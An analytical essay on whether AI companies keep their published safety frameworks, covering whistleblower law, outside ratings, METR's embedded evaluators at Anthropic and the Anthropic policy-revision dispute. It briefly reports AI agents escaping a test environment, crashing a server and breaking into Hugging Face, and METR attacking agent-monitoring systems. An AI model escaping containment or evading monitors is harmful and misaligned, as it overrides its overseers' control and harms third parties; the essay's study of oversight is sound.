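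Others hoped the number of names would matter more than the text. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at every company, and in China, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. The letter was an attempt to create common knowledge across many companies, as a framework can among colleagues at one company and did for the tester.

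### Whom California protects

Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has given some of these employees legal protection. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports a breach of one is reporting a violation of law. California's general whistleblower statute already protects employees who report violations to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to investigate. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation occurred. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, counts this protection for reporting framework breaches as one of the law's main gains.

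Whether an employee is reporting a violation of law can depend on which document the company has broken. According to Not For Private Gain, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI wrote for SB 53 omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability. An employee who reported only a breach of that promise might not be reporting a violation of law. She could still argue that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law also forbids.

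Warnings about dangers that break no law get narrower protection. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects these warnings only when they come from employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees can report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons assistance, certain crimes by an unsupervised AI system, or a loss of control. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate.

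Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company has to update the person who made the report every month and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it for requiring the internal channel and workplace notices of these rights.

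LawAI finds several gaps in SB 53's whistleblower protections. Contractors get no protection, though companies often hire them to attack and evaluate models. The law doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the public, even in an emergency. A covered employee can use the anonymous channel in good faith, but if the company identifies them and retaliates, they have a claim under SB 53 only if the report also met the stricter test of reasonable cause. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee who sues can also win damages.

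Earlier drafts of the bill covered contractors, board members and most employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments removed them from the definition of a whistleblower between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the last weeks before the bill passed. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details. Tracy Rosenberg of the group Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, complained that the bill had been "winnowed down" to certain jobs and certain threats. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that companies feared for their trade secrets and that broader protection would have invited unfair use.

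The critics are right that the definition became narrower. But a covered employee can still report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, because the statute defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk". The newspaper therefore goes too far when it reports that the law protects people only after harm has occurred. It is hard, though, to judge in advance whether a risk might hurt more than 50 people.

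Nobody can yet say how much employees use these rights. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Attorney General will not publish the first anonymised summary of their reports before January 2027.

### Whether standards depend on believers

Karnofsky thinks a safety policy works where some employees believe in it. Belief was not enough for OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose members had chosen to work on alignment. The company had publicly promised them computing power, but they still lost to the managers who controlled the chips.

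OpenAI still acted on its safety framework after losing many of the employees who believed in it. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers, including Schulman, who left after Sutskever and Leike, and several safety leaders left in 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its upcoming Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "critical" threshold. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that even more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, employees were still part of the reason OpenAI followed its standard, because the company needed them and they could quit.

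There are other explanations. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A frightening incident can persuade even managers who never cared much for the framework. The delays the board committee requested are also some evidence against Karnofsky, since they show that directors can enforce a standard themselves. But directors still depend on staff to tell them what is happening.

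Employees who believe in safety work also move between companies. Leike and two of the researchers on Fortune's list, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, signed the July letter as employees of Anthropic. thezvi reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Signing is only a rough measure of belief, especially when the chief executive has signed too. Still, a company with so many of these people might have done much of the same work without publishing anything, which makes Karnofsky's claim hard to test at Anthropic, where he watched the policy work.

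### When "we complied" ends the argument

A written rule can also help the manager. Suppose the company did test the final version and it passed, but the tester saw the model behave strangely in a way the framework doesn't cover. Her manager can reply that the release meets the company's published standard, whereas without the standard he would have had to discuss the behaviour.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. It isn't clear which rule, if any, the responders had in mind, but they seem to have considered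 whether they had to stop the evaluation rather than the more important question of whether they should.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. This at least gave critics inside and outside the company detailed reasoning to dispute, which a bare statement of compliance would not have.

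Employees can keep arguing for safety through a reporting channel if it accepts concerns other than breaches of the standard. OpenAI's channel does on paper, because employees can also object to how the company implements its framework. Some objections are too broad even for that. Jacob Coxon, who signed the July letter and resigned from Anthropic in September, worried that AI was being developed unsafely and underestimated. An employee could have the same worries at a company that had followed every line of its policy.

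## How outsiders check a company against its own words

Researchers, reporters and legislators rarely see what an employee sees. They have the published standard and whatever else the company chooses to release. To hold the company to its words, they have to work out what it would do if it followed the standard, find evidence of what it did, publicise any difference and see whether the company responds.

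An outside check can fail at any step. The company's wording may be too vague to predict what it will do, or the evidence may exist only on its servers. The company may interpret its promise so that its conduct doesn't count as a breach. Even if critics establish a breach, the press may ignore it, or the company may wait for people to lose interest. Early failures do the most damage, because if a promise permits almost anything, critics will rarely have a breach to publicise.

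### What frameworks let a reader predict

SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to establish what the frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score, and the researchers weighted the criteria within each area by how important they judged them to be.

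One criterion is risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. A company could express it as a number of deaths from a biological weapon or an amount of damage from a cyberattack, and a description of a scenario also counts. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions risk tolerance, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. The researchers gave lower scores for discretionary language such as "we may consider" than for "we will".

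Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, was third with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and almost none described a process for discovering kinds of danger they had not already listed. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

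The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and accept that a young industry will do badly against industries with decades of practice, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what safety requires. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. The researchers calculated that a company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

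At least one company has already put each of these provisions in writing, which weakens the excuse that firmer commitments are impractical. The potential gain is largest in governance, where the best provisions add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor doesn't require any new science. In risk analysis, where much of the science is missing, the best provisions add up to only 39%.

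A document that scored 54% would be better, though it would not necessarily make a company safer. A company could copy the best wording from its rivals without changing anything it does. The scores also go out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

Companies sometimes change a standard just when outsiders could have used it to check them. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 it released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. xAI hadn't broken a promise, because the earlier version was only a draft, but anyone who had used it to predict how xAI would treat such a model would have been wrong.

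### The LeCun test

To apply the "LeCun test", outsiders imagine a sceptic carrying out a company's safety policy and consider whether the policy would still reassure them. This sets aside trust in the company's leaders, which can make even a vague policy reassuring. The test is named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has long dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe. The imagined sceptic follows the rules as he honestly understands them, and where they call for judgement, he judges that the model is fine.

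Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's current policy. Even a sceptic applying it would have to publish a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders would notice if he didn't. But the threshold for known weapons depends on the word "significantly". If a trial found that novices did somewhat better with the model than without it, the sceptic could sincerely say that the help was not significant, and no outsider could prove that he had broken the policy.

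Karnofsky replies that no text can pass the test yet. He is probably right about the most important decisions. To bind the sceptic, a company would have to state in advance which results mean danger and which safeguards are enough, and nobody knows how to do that well. Anthropic tried to do this with the predefined tests in its first policy and gave up.

Karnofsky's answer is to rely on employees who believe in the policy, but outsiders can't see what employees believe. If no policy text can bind a sceptic, outsiders can't tell from reading it whether sceptics or believers run the company, so they need other evidence.

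Karnofsky's reply does not excuse every vague sentence. A company may not be able to define "significant" help, but it can say who has the power to stop a release, and SaferAI found that many frameworks leave this unclear. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks suit companies' internal work on risk better than external accountability. Karnofsky largely agrees, but he and SaferAI disagree about how much better the frameworks could be now, and the 54% figure supports SaferAI's view.

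### Finding evidence of conduct

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and labelling AI-generated content. Nine other companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024.

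The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched for documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find any they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence for its own score.

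The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and had less than six months to produce evidence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores.

Companies did far worse on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The indicators covered cybersecurity, detection of insider threats and limits on which staff can access the weights. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public documentation. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had not promised to publish evidence of compliance. Some of the sixteen also do little model development, so they have few weights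 to protect.

Outsiders can check a company's watermarking much more easily than its protection against theft of a model's weights. A watermark is a hidden signal in an image or recording that lets software recognise it as AI-generated. Companies like to announce watermarks, and a reporter can test one by generating a picture and running it through the company's detection tool. She can't find out whether an employee could copy the weights and leave with them. Outside pressure therefore falls more heavily on the commitments outsiders can check, although a failure to meet the others could be worse, since someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

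Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had any effect. The AI search went back to the start of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed, so some companies may have earned points for work they had already begun. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to meet a commitment six months after making it, partly so that readers can tell whether the companies changed their behavior. Each company would still be the one judging what it would have done without the commitment, but readers would at least have a claim to examine.

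### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025, went through every step. Google had signed the White House commitments, which included reporting publicly on safety evaluations. It had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed in Seoul, in which companies promise to be open about how they carry out their commitments and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help assess their models.

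A reasonable reader would predict from these promises that Google would release a major new model with a report on its safety tests, including who outside the company had taken part. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for such a report, so this prediction rested partly on the promise's purpose. People need to know about a model's risks when they start using it, so a report that comes much later is far less useful.

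The evidence was easy to find because the dates were public. About three weeks after the release, Google published a first model card (its name for a system card) with little on safety testing. It published a much fuller version on 28 April, when users had already had the model for more than a month. Google reported in this version that the model had improved markedly in areas such as hacking but had not reached a dangerous level.

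Google disputed the comparison. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who was in charge of the Gemini product, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a model card would come when the model became generally available. The critics had the better argument, since calling a release experimental doesn't make the people using the model any safer. A company does learn things from a limited trial that belong in a final report, but this trial wasn't very limited, because Google had just opened the model to all its free users.

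At the end of August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to set a timetable for publishing its safety evaluations. They also complained that Google had mentioned outside testers without naming them.

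Google DeepMind told *Time* magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It also named three outside firms that had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the company said the institute had received the model only after its public release.

The lawmakers got no admission from Google, but they did get information it had previously withheld. It came five months after the release, too late to affect anyone's decision about that model. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on tests under its framework. The criticism may have helped, but European rules and a new Californian law had also given Google reasons to publish.

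Google's delay was unusually easy for outsiders to spot, because they only had to check the dates. Showing that Google had run a test badly would have been much harder. Other watchdogs also rely largely on public documents. One of them, The Midas Project, has accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework.

### What company ratings measure

Ratings combine many such comparisons into a single grade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The experts assess the companies' frameworks and other subjects, such as current harms from their products and the information they share. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or worse. The latest edition, from summer 2026, still finds gaps in the leading companies' frameworks.

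A company can improve some ratings by writing alone. This is true of the ratings in SaferAI's study, because the researchers scored only the companies' frameworks. Their earlier ratings counted all public documents, but they dropped that method partly because large companies publish more, and partly because a system card describes one model at one moment. The change makes the comparison fairer, but the ratings now depend entirely on what companies promise.

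Counting evidence beyond a company's written commitments can change how it compares with others. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence such as research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Meta had made clearer promises, but this doesn't show that it had done more. It had written more explicit accounts of how its models could cause harm and firmer promises to monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind had used more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

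xAI received the second-highest score in the SaferAI study for describing how disasters might happen. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework included a promise to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues give this example themselves, as a warning that a company with detailed commitments and poor follow-through can score too well. A careful company that publishes little would have the opposite problem.

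Broader ratings come closer to measuring behaviour, but much of their evidence is still what companies publish or tell the raters, so the easiest way to improve a grade is often to publish another document. This can be useful, because a firmer promise makes later criticism easier. The complaint about Gemini, for example, would have been weaker if Google had promised nothing. But someone still has to check later whether the company kept its promise.

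### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually need a company's consent to check whether it does what it says. In September 2026, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like that of employees. Part of their job would be to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", the step outsiders otherwise find hardest.

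On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

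METR had already worked inside some companies. In March 2026, it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and it later did the same at OpenAI with another research group, Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. An outsider could learn from a company's framework that it monitors its agents, but not that the monitoring has these weaknesses.

The first large test of the closer relationship came on 5 November, when METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models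 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version sounded less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a factor of two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that an overall speed-up above two "seems plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

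Anthropic's public sentence gave readers more confidence than the company had, though it was defensible and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No one could have made that comparison properly from the public report.

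Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. For the November publications, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) said Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR could freely share its main conclusions. Some of the removed evidence was hard to describe without revealing it, so METR added a table of what it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered far less in March, when METR reviewed a report on the risk that an Anthropic model would sabotage the company's work. METR counted five in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and thought none did much harm to public understanding.

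SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

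The point about power is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to placing government inspectors inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its inspectors. METR wrote in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. The pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had similar limits, because the four companies could drop out quietly, though they had no right to approve the text.

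Anthropic's announcement of the current arrangement makes it harder to end quietly. METR has also shown its independence at least once, by publishing the view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold when the company had said otherwise. The staffing problem should ease, since METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). However, outsiders can't repeat an analysis if they aren't allowed to see the data.

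METR has had some success in getting Anthropic to respond. It found that the first version it received of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to fix this in the public version, and promised to publish a further review if any other changes affected its opinion. Unlike Google's critics, METR could raise its criticism before the public text was final, when the company could still easily correct it.

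Anthropic has been less accommodating about the redactions in the November assessment. A committee of British MPs asked for the complete text, and Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but wrote that the missing material could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

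The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. In a letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) accepted that Anthropic had a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a committee that could read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, legislators can check METR's reasoning against the evidence, though the public will have to trust the legislators as well.

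## What the public learns about a company's position

Most people read a company's framework, or more likely a news story about it, and form an opinion of the company without ever checking its conduct against the framework. They may draw conclusions about what the company considers dangerous, what it thinks would make AI safe, what it will do, and what it wants others to do. A single passage can be good evidence for some of these conclusions and poor evidence for the rest.

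### Four inferences from one row

Anthropic's current policy covers AI systems that automate research, which the company fears could speed up progress enough to upset the global balance of power. Its models would reach the policy's threshold if, for example, they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic writes that a developer should then show that its models would not significantly help even a malicious employee with the highest level of access cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone at the company, including the chief executive.

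The row is good evidence of what Anthropic considers dangerous and what it thinks would make AI safe, since a company gains little by inventing a need to restrain its own chief executive. But readers can't infer much from it about what Anthropic will do, because the controls on the chief executive are among its recommendations for the industry, and it doesn't promise to follow those alone. Anthropic does plan to log and search its own development work, which would help but falls well short of the recommendation.

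Anthropic wants third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. It is easy to ask for this in a policy, so a better test is how hard the company pushes for it elsewhere. In April 2026 thezvi complained that Anthropic's leaders had rarely described the situation with proper urgency. One commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, wanted Dario Amodei to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, instead of treating the lack of political will as unchangeable. Three months later Amodei signed the letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, which is stronger evidence of what he wants than anything in the policy.

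### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs the sender nothing and nobody can hold the sender to it. Cheap talk can be true, and people can learn from it if the sender has no reason to mislead them. A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for someone bluffing. For example, only a firm that makes reliable washing machines can afford to guarantee them for ten years, so buyers learn more from the guarantee than from the word "reliable" on the box.

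A signal works only if bluffing hurts a company more than honesty does. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 10 points to an AI company. A cautious company loses 5 points by promising to pause, because it would often want to pause anyway, while a reckless company loses 20. Only the cautious company makes the promise, so the public can believe it. But if any company could rewrite its promise later and lose only 3 points from bad press, the reckless company would promise too, gain the reputation, and rewrite the promise when it became inconvenient, so the public could no longer tell the two companies apart.

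A company risks little by publishing a threshold statement while its models are far below the threshold. The statement may even be good advertising, since a company that warns about what its next models could do is also boasting about them. The risk grows as its models get closer, because the company then has to announce that one has crossed the threshold or explain why it hasn't.

A company usually has more to lose by publishing an admission of risk, which can frighten customers, attract regulators and help anyone who later sues the company over its safety claims. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but added that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The admission is believable because it weakens the company's own conclusion.

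Anthropic now promises to admit when it thinks its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", whether or not other companies' models account for much of the danger. Holden Karnofsky defends the February 2026 rewrite of the company's policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), and argues that such honesty will be easier now that an admission no longer triggers drastic requirements. He is probably right, but each admission may also tell the public less. Under the old policy, a company that admitted to crossing a high threshold would have put its business at risk, so it would hardly have made the admission without believing it.

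A company that promises to pause makes most of the sacrifice later, if at all. Anthropic's first policy did require the company to manage its plans and finances in advance so that it could afford a pause, but the main penalty for dropping the promise was that people would be angry. Karnofsky wishes people would judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening the policy. But thezvi points out that this anger was what enforced the promise. A promise can't reassure people much if they are expected not to mind when the company withdraws it.

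Karnofsky answers that revising the policy was difficult, since he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year. That difficulty was real, but readers of the policy could not see it, so they could not consider it when deciding how much to trust the promise.

### What Anthropic had promised

People who followed Anthropic closely still disagree about whether its earlier policy bound it to stop. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the discussion under Karnofsky's post that employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy tied the company to the mast. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can't go to the Sirens. Habryka had been asking about many people's understanding that Anthropic would not push forward the state of the art in AI. Employees disputed that the company had broken any such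 promise, but told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

Most of these conversations were private, but Habryka gives a public example. Someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions "are very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. He quoted the policy's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if Anthropic became able to scale faster than it could follow its own safety procedures.

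In 2026 Hubinger answered that he had only been explaining the limits set in the text, and that whether Anthropic might change them was a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website whose staff assure a worried user that the privacy policy clearly forbids sharing private messages. A week later, the staff change the policy under a clause that allows them to, and then share the messages.

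The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic announced its change in advance, while the website's user finds out too late. But Habryka is right about how most people would understand the assurance. Hubinger seems to have expected the commitments to matter. He had predicted a substantial chance that they would force Anthropic to pause at some point, and he and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. According to Habryka, the market's terms made no exception for changes to the policy. By April 2026, the market's probability of a pause was about zero.

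Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it specifically warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Yet he accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause even if others did not, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". He did not work at Anthropic when it wrote the policy, and Habryka exempts him from the complaint, saying that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him.

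Habryka is right only if the employees said roughly what he remembers and were senior enough for a listener to take their word as the company's. It must also have been reasonable to think that the right to revise covered the details of the policy and not the pause itself. Karnofsky's view, by contrast, requires that readers had fair warning that the company could drop the central promise too.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, supports Habryka's account of what employees said, though he thinks the quotation from Hubinger is a bad example, taken out of context. He grants that many employees, and much of the first policy, presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism, though an employee has little to gain by writing that in public.

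Anthropic called the contents of its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) "commitments". It made the policy more flexible in October 2024, but the changelog still referred to a commitment to hold models back until the safeguards were adequate. A reader could fairly conclude that revisions would change the details but keep the commitment.

Karnofsky can point to weaker language in the 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company wrote that if the required safeguards weren't ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", which might mean something less than stopping. Version 2 also had a clause under which Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But thezvi reads that clause as a provision for emergencies, and Anthropic did not invoke it. The company rewrote the policy when the situation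 it feared had, in its own words, "not yet arisen".

Even Karnofsky's own writing on the subject can be read either way. Another participant in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion quoted an earlier report of his, in which a model company promises that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" until its safeguards are ready. A reader who stopped there would have come away with Habryka's view, but Karnofsky pointed to a later passage in the same report, which suggests an escape clause for when a less careful rival is close to building more capable models.

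### Promises made by impression

People can make a promise without saying "I promise". If a man tells a friend on Monday, "I'm driving to the airport on Friday, so don't book a taxi", he has promised her a lift. He can still change his mind, but he should warn her in time and admit that he is letting her down. He has this obligation because he knows she is relying on him and lets her continue to.

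The part of the case with the least public evidence is whether anyone relied on Anthropic in this way. A commenter called aysja wrote that many people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in such claims, but had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom and who acted on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that the company had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to dismiss critics. Thomas agreed that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment, though less than talk of not pushing the frontier had.

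Habryka describes another way people relied on Anthropic's commitments. When people told him it was vital for America to beat China to powerful AI, he would answer that China would just steal the model. They replied that this was wrong, because Anthropic had committed to protecting its models against such theft. Habryka thought this protection was unachievable without drastic measures, and Karnofsky now largely agrees. If Habryka's account is accurate, these people mistook a statement of what safety would require for a prediction of what Anthropic would achieve, and planned accordingly.

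On balance, Anthropic did make a promise, though a weaker one than "we will stop whatever happens". It used the language of commitment, its staff repeated the message, and it did too little to correct people who took it seriously. Because it had reserved the right to revise, it could change course if it gave notice, which it did. It was less willing to admit that it had let anyone down. Karnofsky and Thomas accepted some blame on Anthropic's behalf, but its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

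Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls unworkable. His complaint is about accountability, and it affects how people should read the new text, in which Anthropic still says "we commit" to various measures. He and thezvi would prefer "intend". Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy", which is clumsy but probably the most accurate. Anthropic is telling readers what its current rules require and that it will publish any change to them, but not that the rules will last.

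### The grey zone

A company that intends to keep a promise may still be unable to tell when it has to act on it. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" that begins when a company can no longer make a good case that the risk from its model is low, and ends when it can convince most people that the risk is high, which may come much later.

Biological weapons are the clearest example. Anthropic writes that its models can pass most biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But a good score doesn't show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon, because written tests leave out much of what laboratory work involves. The company supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

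Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to persuade governments to act.

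This makes threshold announcements hard to interpret. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model was dangerous, but someone who saw the news might have concluded that the company thought it was. OpenAI's pause over its Astra model in August 2026 could be misread in the same way. An announcement that a model has *not* crossed a threshold is no easier to interpret, because the model may be nowhere near the threshold or so close that the decision required a judgement call. Williams and Freund add that, under Anthropic's old policy, the pressure not to declare a threshold crossed could have misled the public.

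Companies could reduce the confusion by publishing separate judgements of how strong the case is that the risk is low and how strong the case is that it is high. Anthropic's risk reports could include both, because they are supposed to describe the level of risk whatever it is. However, Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

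Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused alone in the grey zone, where it can't measure the risk, would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm. But aysja thinks the grey zone calls for more caution, because a company there can't know whether it is acting safely. Both could be right, because Karnofsky is talking about what would persuade other people and aysja about what is dangerous. If a company can't tell how large the risk is, that is an important part of its position, and the public should hear it more plainly than a threshold announcement allows.

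### Whether the policies oversell safety

Critics warned in 2023 that the name "responsible scaling policy" would mislead people. It implies that there is a responsible way to keep building more powerful models, and that a company should carry on unless something goes wrong. OpenAI at first called its approach a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" instead, a name that doesn't imply the result is responsible. Another suggested name, "Conditional Pause Commitments", would describe the policies poorly today.

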